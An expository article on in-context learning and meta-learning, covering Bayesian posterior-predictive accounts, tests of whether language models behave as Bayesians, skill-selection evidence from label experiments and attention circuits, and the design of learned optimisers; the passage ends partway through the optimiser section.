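A network can predict like least squares without minimising squared error internally. When the weights in regression problems are drawn at random, least squares, or something very near it, gives the best possible predictions from the examples. Successful outer training will therefore push a network towards those predictions, using whatever computation its architecture allows. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) use this kind of reasoning to give a general account of learned learners. They argue that an agent with memory, trained over many tasks, comes to behave as if it held a probability for each task and revised these probabilities as data arrived. On this account, the agent acquires the task distribution as its prior through outer training and needs no loss of its own.

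### Why the best predictor is a posterior

In the two-level problem, let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that outer training draws task $\theta$. The learner receives that task's data $D$ and assigns a probability $q(y \mid D)$ to each possible next observation $y$. Its loss is $-\log q(y \mid D)$ for the $y$ that occurs, which is the usual loss for language models.

Now collect all the training sequences that begin with the same $D$. Several tasks could have produced them. By Bayes' rule, the share that came from task $\theta$ is

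$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,p(D \mid \theta')}$$

If observations are independent once the task is fixed, the next observation in this group is $y$ with frequency

$$\bar{p}(y \mid D) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\, p(y \mid \theta)$$

The learner has to give the same answer for every sequence in the group, because it has seen the same data in each. Its average loss there is

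$$-\sum_y \bar{p}(y \mid D) \log q(y \mid D) = H(\bar{p}) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar{p}\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(\bar{p})$ is the randomness left in the next observation, and no learner can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the true frequencies are $\bar{p}$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The best learner therefore outputs $\bar{p}$, the posterior predictive, which averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each by the task's prior and its fit to the data so far.

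On this account, the apparent learning is conditioning on evidence. The learner's answers improve along a sequence because a longer $D$ is compatible with fewer tasks. Some writers prefer not to call this learning.

The prior also limits the learner's extra loss while it works out which task it faces. With $N$ equally common tasks, the mixture gives any data at least $1/N$ of the probability that the true task gives it. The learner's total log loss over the whole sequence is therefore at most $\log N$ more than that of a predictor that had the right task from the start. For the sixteen Boolean functions of Younger and colleagues, that is four bits, the length of the code in their network's memory cells. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports a bound of the same form for data from a mixture of $N$ transformers, with an error of at most $\log(N)/\tau$ at context length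 $\tau$.

### Coins and lines under different priors

The following calculations are illustrations. Two learners see three heads in four tosses. Outer training gave the first one coins of every bias between 0 and 1, in equal proportion. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses its posterior predictive is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

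which here is 4/6, or 0.667. Ortega and colleagues use this rule as an example of what a trained memory has to do. Two running counts are enough, and each toss adds one to one of them.

The second learner trained only on the two kinds of coin from the earlier lookup table, with biases 0.8 and 0.2 in equal numbers. Among 10,000 of its training sequences, the opening heads, heads, heads, tails occurs about 512 times with the 0.8 coins (5,000 × 0.8³ × 0.2) and 32 times with the 0.2 coins. Of these 544 sequences, about 416 continue with heads, so the best prediction is 416/544, or 0.765. The observed frequency of heads in the opening was 0.75, and the two priors lead to predictions on opposite sides of it.

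More data need not make the two learners' predictions converge. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, the first predicts 0.52 and the second predicts 0.798. For the second, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so four more heads than tails make the odds 256 to 1. Its prior gives a fair coin zero probability, which no amount of data can raise. But the derivation averages over sequences that occur in training. Either of the second learner's coins would produce 52 heads in 100 tosses less than once in many millions of attempts, so training would hardly penalise a real network for departing from the formula here.

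The same contrast appears in regression. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3 again, with noise of variance 0.25 in the answers. If the weights in outer training came from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean of the weight is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 0.25/1} = \frac{10}{5.25} = 1.905$$

and the prediction is 5.71. This is ridge regression, with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. If outer training used only the two tasks "weight +1" and "weight −1", neither fits the pairs well, but the squared errors add up to 5 under the first and 45 under the second. The first task is then more probable by a factor of $e^{80}$, and the prediction is 3.0. Experiments on task diversity ask how many distinct tasks it takes before a network behaves as if it had trained on the smooth prior.

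One gradient step at rate 0.1 also gave 3.0 on this prompt. A second prompt, with the answers doubled to 4 and 8, distinguishes the two explanations. The gradient step gives 6.0 on it, while the learner with two tasks still gives 3.0.

The derivation describes only the best learner's output, so it applies both to a network that reaches 5.71 by reducing a penalised squared error and to one that divides 10 by 5.25. It therefore shows that adaptation can be explained without an inner loss, but not that a given network lacks one. The penalty of 0.25 comes from the training problems, so explaining it does not require the network to have a preference for small weights.

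### What the outer loss still decides

Under log loss, the learner outputs a whole distribution. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive. Under absolute error it is the median, and under a loss that counts only right and wrong it is the most likely value. For example, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the two-coin learner after three heads in four tosses should output 0.765 under squared error but 1 under absolute error. Predicting 1 is better under absolute error because it is off by 0.235 on average, compared with 0.36 for predicting 0.765. Someone who knew the prior but assumed the learner was trained on squared error would wrongly infer from the output of 1 that it assigns heads a probability of 1.

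For agents that act, the equivalent choice is how training turns outcomes into a score. Standard meta-reinforcement learning rewards the average return, so a fully trained agent is indifferent between a guaranteed return of zero and a gamble that averages zero. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed how agents respond to risk by altering how their training experience was generated. If something in the training environment anticipates the agent's plans and helps them succeed, the agent becomes risk-seeking. To make agents sensitive to ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown, they let the agent see the outputs of an ensemble of models, which disagree when a situation is unfamiliar. The agent could then learn from experience how to respond to disagreement. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the resulting policies as no longer Bayes-optimal,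 so a list of tasks and their frequencies would not have been enough to predict them.

### Recurrent networks compared with the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the account on 14 tasks simple enough for them to compute the optimal behaviour. In ten, an LSTM trained on log loss predicted the next observation. Three of these used coins, three used a three-sided die, two used exponentially distributed numbers and two used draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean, each with its own prior. The other four were bandit tasks, in which an agent trained on discounted reward repeatedly chose between two arms with unknown payoffs and had to balance trying out an arm against using the one that looked better. Every episode lasted 20 steps.

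In the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared the LSTM with the Bayes-optimal predictor by giving both the same observations, summing the KL divergence between their predictions over each episode, and averaging over 500 episodes. In the bandit tasks, they compared the reward earned, because several policies can be equally good. They trained ten networks per task and found the results virtually indistinguishable from the optimum.

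They also followed the networks during training. The ten runs behaved differently from one another early on, then all approached the Bayes-optimal behaviour. Ortega and colleagues had predicted that this behaviour would be a fixed point of outer training, meaning that further training leaves it unchanged. This follows from the derivation, since no change can lower the average loss once $q$ equals $\bar{p}$. The experiment shows that gradient descent reaches this fixed point, at least on these tasks.

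The two systems could still produce similar outputs in different ways, so Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first, and the translated states follow one another correctly and give the same outputs. The optimal coin predictor's state is a pair of counts, while the LSTM's is 64 numbers. After feeding both the same sequences, the researchers reduced the LSTM's state to its few main dimensions and trained a small network to translate it into the optimal predictor's state. They then measured how far the translated state was from the true one, and how much the output changed when computed from the translated state. Both errors were almost negligible. Translating optimal states into LSTM states worked less well and did not always preserve the outputs.

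They attribute the asymmetry to redundancy in the LSTM's memory. The optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, but the LSTM may be in a different state after each, and no translation can map the predictor's single state to both. Training doesn't reward a compact memory. This redundancy also makes the state comparison weaker evidence than it looks. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' states translated well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. The output comparison is more informative because it depends on how the network uses its memory.

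The account assumes that some setting of the weights gives the optimal behaviour and that training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues explored the first assumption by replacing the LSTM with networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Networks with short windows performed much worse. Extending the window to the whole episode nearly restored performance in some tasks, including the die tasks, but in others performance levelled off. On the second assumption, they found that networks only three units wide could in principle hold everything the prediction tasks required, but the smallest networks trained slowly and erratically, so they used 32 units. They leave open what kinds of suboptimal learner appear when either assumption fails, as it may on harder tasks.

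### A prior over documents

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the task distribution implicit in ordinary text a definite form, starting from the fact that a document keeps to a theme or format over many sentences. In their model, each document begins with the draw of a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, which moves from name to nationality to occupation. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that steps between unseen states and emits a token at each. Good next-token prediction then requires inferring the concept from the text so far. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same inference makes the biography concept probable, and "Polish" along with it:

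$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

This is the posterior predictive again, with concepts in place of coins. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model has fitted the distribution of its training text exactly, so the formula describes its output by definition. They still have to prove that the right concept outweighs the others.

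The difficulty is that prompts do not look like training text. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every concept, and the standard convergence theorems do not apply. Xie and colleagues compare the prompt's true concept $\theta^*$ with each rival $\theta$ by the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

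The likelihood of the rival relative to $\theta^*$ is $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$, which vanishes as examples accumulate if $r_n$ settles below zero. They show that this happens if the evidence in one example outweighs the distortion from the unnatural join between examples. The evidence is the KL divergence between the two concepts' predictions, summed over the example's tokens. For example, if each token contributes 0.5 and the join can cancel up to 2, a three-token example provides only 1.5, which may not be enough. A ten-token example provides 5, leaving a margin of 3, so each one cuts the rival's relative likelihood by a factor of about 20. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins, and tokens in both the question and the answer count.

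Xie and colleagues also built a small synthetic data set along these lines, on which transformers and LSTMs both learned in context. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the latent concepts in the training text were crucial. Some of the results do not follow from the theory. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same loss on the training distribution. The theory cannot account for this difference, because it derives everything from that distribution and assumes a perfect fit. The theorem also requires the prompt's concept to be among those of the training text, so it does not cover tasks that no document exemplifies.

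Later work applies the formula to large models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats their outputs as inference over latent concepts. It aims to use the same Bayesian model to describe activation steering, which alters a model's behaviour by changing its activations directly.

### Whether language models are consistent Bayesians

A Bayesian learner's predictions have to be consistent with one another, and researchers can check this without knowing its prior. For example, after three heads in four tosses, the learner with coins of every bias gives heads a probability of 0.667 on the fifth. Before it sees the fifth toss, its prediction for the sixth has to average over both outcomes of the fifth. Its rule gives 5/7 for the sixth if the fifth is heads and 4/7 if it is tails, so the average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, or 0.667 again.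 The two predictions match because the learner gets no new information about the coin until it sees the fifth toss.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test. They call the condition the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for all } k$$

The property has to hold whenever a learner's probabilities are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the observations leaves the probability of the whole sequence unchanged. De Finetti proved that exchangeable probabilities are exactly those of a Bayesian learner that treats the observations as independent draws from one unknown source. The motivating case is a drug company asking a language model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial. A model that violates the property could give different answers depending on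 which patient it fills in first.

Falck and colleagues gave models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 a list of observations, had them continue it many times, and compared statistics of the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model. When the prompt contained 50 coin tosses and the continuations were 25 tosses long, most models stayed within the expected range, although GPT-4 often did not. Models left the range more often when the continuations were 100 tosses long. On draws from a bell curve, every model failed in at least some settings, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the rate expected of a Bayesian model as data accumulated. The rate was close to this for the largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, but too slow for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that their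 results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Some of these failures are weaker evidence than others. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate over a long continuation, so they kept the continuations fairly short. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step makes at least one error in 22% of continuations of length 25 and in 63% of those of length 100. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the older GPT-3. This would fit the Bayesian account, since its derivation applies to systems trained purely to predict and doesn't cover how later training changes their predictions.

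A model that fails the test could still be conditioning on a prior over texts, in which order usually matters. In the model of Xie and colleagues, the examples in a prompt are not independent under the training distribution, so even an exact posterior predictive could change when two examples swap places. Failing the test therefore shows only that a model does not treat the prompt purely as a list of independent draws. But this defence can protect the account from almost any evidence, because every language model assigns a probability to every complete text, and its next-token predictions are trivially the conditional probabilities of that distribution. The claim that a model is Bayesian therefore has content only if it specifies the prior.

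Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, name a reference prior and reply to Falck and colleagues by examining how much the inconsistency adds to prediction loss. They accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for unordered data. Their theorem splits the average extra loss from predicting with one arbitrary ordering into the extra loss that remains after averaging the predictions over orderings and a penalty for not averaging. Suppose, for illustration, that the right probability is 0.667 and a model gives 0.700 for one order of the examples and 0.633 for another. The average is right, so all the extra loss comes from the penalty. That penalty is about 0.004 bits per prediction, so a visible difference between orderings can add very little loss.

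With 256 symbols in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's measured extra loss was 0.020 bits for binary sequences and 0.039 bits for sequences with four possible symbols, after a 1% uniform guess was mixed into the model's probabilities. With so much data, nearly every sensible method agrees with the Bayesian answer, so the results for short prompts are more informative. After four symbols, the model's order-averaged predictions on binary sequences were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian reference and about 0.15 bits from a rule that repeats the observed frequencies. With four possible symbols, the distances were 0.12 and 0.88 bits.

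Qwen2.5-7B matched Bayesian prediction less closely on regression. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with query 3, the posterior predictive has variance 0.68, compared with 0.25 for a least-squares line plus noise, because two noisy pairs leave the slope uncertain. With four pairs, the model's predictions were closer to the full Bayesian distribution than to the least-squares one in 95% of prompts, but they were still 0.77 bits away from it, and 0.13 bits away after 100 pairs. The experiments also provide little evidence about which prior the model has. After three heads in four tosses, the reference prior of Chlon and colleagues would give heads a probability of 0.70 and the uniform prior 0.667, and the results do not consistently favour either.

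To study the mechanism, they copied a small component of the activations from one prompt into another with different symbol counts. This reproduced most of the difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts, while random components of the same size had no such effect. The model therefore uses something like the running counts that Mikulik and colleagues looked for in LSTMs. They also trained small transformers on coin tosses with and without position encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. The order of the tosses had a small effect on the predictions with each of four common encodings, and no effect without one. Part of the departure from the Bayesian ideal therefore comes from the architecture and would remain even if the model were trained only on coin tosses.

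The reply applies only to predicting the next real observation. In Falck and colleagues' clinical trial example, the model's own samples are fed back into its prompt, so a small error at each step can still shift the final estimate. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises this objection to social scientists' use of language models in place of human subjects. It grants that such models can imitate the optimal Bayesian predictor in controlled settings, but warns that their predictions drift where a true posterior would converge.

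## The view that context selects a skill already learned

The prior from outer training could be little more than a list of finished skills. On this view, a language model learns during outer training to translate, to add, and to judge whether a review is favourable, and most of what looks like learning in context is identifying which of these skills the prompt's examples require.

### The argument from arithmetic

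Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic by giving it 50 solved problems before each new one. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) asked what those 50 problems could be for. If GPT-3 had learned real arithmetic from its training text, he argued, it should hardly need examples to establish that the plus sign has its usual meaning. The examples would matter a great deal if GPT-3 could instead work out arbitrary formal systems, including invented ones where the plus sign means something else, but he doubted that Brown and colleagues meant to claim such a remarkable ability. His best guess was that they meant a model learns how to add from its training text and learns from the prompt that addition is what is wanted. Reynolds and McDonell made a similar claim in 2021, under the name "task location".

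Even on this reading, the experiment did not make sense to nostalgebraist, because nobody who can add needs 50 examples to recognise addition. Picking one of a million equally likely skills takes about 20 bits, so if each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 examples are enough. If the model only recognises the task, its accuracy should rise quickly and then level off. A model that keeps improving over dozens of informative examples is probably doing something more. On SuperGLUE, a collection of difficult language tasks, GPT-3's scores rose with the first example and were fairly flat after that.

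Some of the post's readers concluded the opposite, that GPT-3 must have a general ability to pick up patterns. They argued that it did much better at arithmetic with examples than without them, even though its weights stayed fixed. This doesn't settle the matter, since a model can also recognise a task with fixed weights. In the comments, nostalgebraist suggested a better test, which was to compare GPT-3's performance on real arithmetic with its performance on various "fake arithmetics".

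One result in the GPT-3 paper does look like new learning, and nostalgebraist was puzzled that Brown and colleagues made so little of it. Given a definition of "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". It succeeded in all six trials of this kind. GPT-3 had already learned about jumping and about how English uses new words, but the link between this word and its meaning could only have come from the prompt.

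### Prompts with the wrong labels

A prompt with sixteen labelled film reviews shows what the inputs look like, which labels exist, that each review comes with a label, and which label belongs to which review. A conventional learner could do nothing without that last pairing. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced every label with one drawn at random from the same set, which removed the pairing but kept the rest.

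The experiments used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. Each model answered in two ways, choosing either the label that was most probable given the input or the label that made the input most probable. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets, although the two largest models ran on only six of them. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

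Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the reviews with sentences from an unrelated corpus usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse.

Some random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. A model called MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and 100% in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

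Random labels and all-wrong labels should have very different effects on a learner that weighs the pairings. Suppose a learner has two skills, labelling reviews correctly and labelling them backwards, and expects 5% of the labels in any prompt to be errors. Each label then shifts the odds between the skills by a factor of 19. Sixteen random labels roughly cancel out, so the learner falls back on its prior, which favours correct labelling. Sixteen wrong labels favour the backwards skill by 19¹⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁰, which would overwhelm any reasonable prior. The random-label result is compatible with a learner that uses Bayesian inference to select a skill. The all-wrong result suggests that these models either had no backwards skill to select or made very little use of the pairings.

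MetaICL, a GPT-2 model given extra outer training specifically on in-context learning, depended least on the pairings. Random labels lowered its performance by at most 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that this training encouraged it to rely on whatever was easiest to exploit, such as the format. This seems plausible, because if a model can solve nearly every training task by recognising it, the meta-objective gives it little reward for reading the pairings, even when the training is meant to produce a better learner.

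Min and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels. They also listed exceptions, such as a set of financial news on which GPT-J's score fell nearly 14 points with random labels. Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores.

### Recognising a task and learning one

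Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that ordinary prompts mix together. Task recognition uses the examples only to identify a familiar task. A model that does nothing else would give the same prediction if someone shuffled the labels among the inputs:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Task learning, by contrast, uses the pairs to acquire a mapping that was not in the training text. To measure recognition alone, Pan and colleagues used random labels, as Min and colleagues had done. To measure learning, they removed all instructions from the prompt and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They randomly reassigned these labels for every prompt, because even "0" was biased towards "negative".

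They ran both settings, along with ordinary correct labels, on 16 classification data sets using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from more examples, but large models improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. LLaMA-65B also improved, but still did worse with arbitrary labels than with correct ones.

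These results limit Min and colleagues' conclusion to fairly small models given few examples, the setting for most of their experiments. Pan and colleagues mention that Wei and colleagues obtained similar results in the same year. Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased models' reliance on the labels' usual meanings more than it improved their ability to learn new mappings.

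However, the arbitrary-label experiment requires only modest new learning. The model has to identify sentiment, which it can already classify, as the relevant feature of the reviews, and then learn whether 0 or 1 means "favourable". With two classes, the second step requires a single bit of information. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose much more slowly on natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues concede that large models may be mapping patterns in the prompt to concepts from training, which would make task learning "an advanced form" of recognition.

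In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities during pre-training and found that they compete, rather than simply developing one after the other. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. An adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters. The same amount of outer training can therefore produce models that differ considerably in how much they rely on recognition or learning, and the final training loss may not reveal this difference.

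Models also recognise tasks less reliably than the random-label results might suggest. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tests recognition by checking whether a label in the prompt triggers the name of the task. For example, "Berlin" after "Germany" should trigger "capital". The models passed this test on some data sets and failed it on others. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a model might recognise a task without activating its English name.

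### Circuits for copying and for carrying a task

If examples select a skill, some part of the network has to carry the selection from the examples to the query. Researchers have found two kinds of attention head (a unit within an attention layer) that could do this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described the first kind, induction heads. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, a head in an early layer marks the 0 as following an A, and an induction head in a later layer uses that mark at the final A to predict 0. The copying step of induction heads also appeared in the networks of von Oswald and colleagues.

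*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracks how this circuit forms in small transformers trained on sequences of this type. The researchers measured how much more each head attended to the correct label than to the incorrect one. This difference rose when the loss suddenly dropped to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. They then cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output while keeping the second layer's behaviour unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, so the first layer contributed almost entirely through the induction heads above it.

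Copying can't explain how a model completes "France: Paris, Australia:" with "Canberra", because "Canberra" doesn't appear in the prompt. For such tasks, Hendel and colleagues in 2023 and Todd and colleagues in 2024 found that language models compress the examples into a task vector or function vector, a single direction in the activations that a small number of heads carry to the query. If the model names capitals when this vector is added to a prompt with no examples, the vector is enough to trigger the task. This is probably the most direct support for the selection view, since the vector works on countries that were not among the examples, so their capitals must come from the weights.

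*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads, with function-vector heads in slightly deeper layers. It also compares the effects of disabling each kind. Because many heads score fairly high on both measures, the comparison leaves out function-vector heads that are also among the top 2% of induction heads, and vice versa. The study concludes that function-vector heads drive in-context learning.

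That ranking depends on what one counts as in-context learning. An induction head can pair any two symbols, even if the pair never occurred in training, so it is a small general-purpose learner. A function vector calls up a mapping that the weights already contain, so tests on familiar tasks such as naming capitals will favour function vectors.

### Addition that is off by one

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested six open language models on what is in effect one of nostalgebraist's fake arithmetics. The prompts contained sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. A model that only recognised addition would answer 6, while one that followed the examples would answer 7. Ye and colleagues used numbers up to 999 and kept the right answer out of the examples, so a model could not get it by copying.

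All six models learned the altered rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were nearly perfect with eight examples. All six were released in 2023 or 2024 and are small by 2026 standards. Task learning increased with model size in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so I expect today's largest models to do at least as well, though this is an extrapolation.

To find the mechanism in Gemma-2 (9B), Ye and colleagues ran the model on ordinary sums and on off-by-one sums such as 1+1=3, then copied the outputs of selected heads from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run. If the answer changed from 7 back to 6, those heads had been carrying the extra 1. The heads they found form a circuit like an induction circuit, but it transfers a function instead of a token. They interpret the model as internally computing 2 for 1+1, with one group of heads registering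 the difference between that and the 3 in the prompt, and a second group retrieving this difference at the query and adding 1 to the new sum.

Six heads in the second group were essential. With 16 examples, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. Replacing the outputs of these six heads with their outputs from the ordinary run reduced its accuracy to 0%, and the model gave the standard sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. Ye and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to a prompt of the form "2=2, 3=", where the natural answer is 3. One head made the next digit up more likely, another suppressed the original digit, and a third made all larger digits more likely. Together with three weaker heads, the six produced a shift of exactly one.

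The same heads helped when the task was to shift the letters of multiple-choice answers or to encode letters with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance along the alphabet. So the examples make the model combine two abilities it already has, addition and a reusable way of shifting an answer, rather than select "off-by-one addition" from a list.

This stops working for addition in base 8. In base 8, 25+16 is 43, two more than the decimal answer of 41, because the units add up to more than 7 and carry over. But 60+16 is 76 in both systems, since nothing carries. The model therefore has to learn to add two only when there is a carry. With 32 examples, Gemma-2 made an unnecessary change in 7% of the problems without a carry. In the two kinds of problem that needed a correction, it failed to make the right one 84% and 83% of the time. It had learned something about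 the shift but very little about when to apply it. Someone who knew only that the model could add, shift and compare numbers might well have expected it to succeed.

### Tasks as positions in a small space

A stock of skills need not be a list of separate items. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, consider regression tasks whose weights vary in only a few directions:

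$$w = U\beta$$

Here $w$ is the full weight vector, $U$ contains the few directions that tasks share, and $\beta$ gives the current task's position along them. If the learner already has $U$, it only has to estimate $\beta$ from the prompt. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the answer in every training task is some multiple of their sum. After one example, (1, 0) with answer 2, the learner can work out that $\beta$ is 2 and correctly predict 2 for (0, 1). Least squares without $U$ would choose the smallest weights that fit, (2, 0), and predict 0.

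The same knowledge hurts on a task outside the family. If the true weights are (2, 0) and the second example is the input (0, 1), its answer is 0. No multiple of the sum fits both examples. The best $\beta$ is 1, so the learner predicts 1 for both, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

Tang and colleagues tested whether real language models keep task information in a similarly small space. They built prompts from CounterFact, a data set of factual statements, and corrupted some of them so that the examples no longer shared a relation. They copied part of Llama-3-8B's activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption, while copying all the remaining dimensions restored none. Inserting the subspace activations for a different relation moved the model's answers towards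 that relation, while random subspaces of the same size had little effect. Results on Qwen2.5-7B and on a cross-lingual task were similar.

This is good evidence that a compact signal specifies which task the model performs, as function vectors would suggest. It is much less informative about new learning, because factual relations are the kind of thing a model already has in its weights. Tang and colleagues also note that the whole circuit need not be low-dimensional.

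### What a prompt could then produce

If context only selected skills, the question of an inherited objective would have a simple answer, because outer training would determine everything a prompt could produce and the inner learner would not need a loss of its own. Predicting the learner's behaviour would require a list of its skills and some idea of which ones context selects most easily.

The cases of new learning rule out the simple version of that limit. An inventory of whole tasks would not include the meaning of "farduddle", and it probably would not include off-by-one addition. A weaker version, that a prompt can produce only combinations of things the model learned in outer training, is probably true but predicts much less. A thousand skills give a million ordered pairs, and base-8 addition suggests that a model can have the component skills without being able to combine them. An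 inventory would also have to list the ways the model can combine its skills, which researchers can currently find only by testing.

Evidence of new learning is a weaker objection to the claim that the inner procedure needs no loss. An induction head learns that 0 follows A without measuring any error. The off-by-one circuit is harder to reconcile with the claim, because on Ye and colleagues' account it compares an expected answer with the one in the prompt. Suppose a learner predicts the ordinary sum plus a correction $c$, starting from $c = 0$, so that every prediction is initially too low by 1. The average squared error is $(c-1)^2$, with a gradient of −2 at the start, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves $c$ to 1. The circuit could be doing this, or it could be using the discrepancy to pick "add one" from a small set of shifts. The difficulty with the conditional rule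 in base 8 is consistent with either explanation.

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained one-layer transformers to classify points whose classes changed with every prompt, so recognising a familiar task could not help. The trained networks closely matched one gradient step on a classification loss, but kernel smoothing describes that step equally well, as it does for a single layer in regression.

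## The view that a learned update rule carries its training criterion as a bias

Learned optimisers are easier to study than transformers that learn in context. It is hard to establish whether a transformer reduces a loss inside its forward pass, and for a language model nobody wrote down the task distribution. The people who train a learned optimiser choose its tasks, supply the loss it should reduce and write the meta-objective as a formula, so they can change the formula, repeat the outer training and compare the two rules. If the view is right, a rule scored on its first hundred steps will favour quick gains, and a rule scored on fresh data will favour solutions that tend to generalise, even on problems where neither bias helps.

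### Building and training an update rule

Most recent learned optimisers share a design that Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe in detail. For every weight of the target network, the optimiser keeps several running averages of the gradient $g$:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g, \qquad \beta = 0.9,\; 0.99,\; 0.999$$

If the gradient has been 1 for the first ten steps, the three averages are 0.65, 0.10 and 0.01, so together they indicate how long a trend has lasted. Another average follows the squared gradient, which measures its typical size, and further averages do the same for whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. A small neural network receives these numbers along with the current gradient and the current value of the weight. In a version that Metz and colleagues published in 2022, this network has 39 inputs, two hidden layers of four units and 197 weights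 of its own. It outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m'$ for each weight $\theta$ of the target network, which then changes by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\, m'}$$

The same 197 numbers serve every weight in the target network, however large that network is.

At first these numbers are random and the rule is useless. Outer training draws a task, such as a small image classifier with random starting weights, and lets the rule train it for $T$ steps. Researchers call this run an unroll. The meta-loss is usually the average of the losses along the way:

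$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L(\theta_t)\Big]$$

Some researchers use only the loss at the end of the run. Outer training changes the rule's weights $\phi$ to lower $J$ and repeats this over many tasks.

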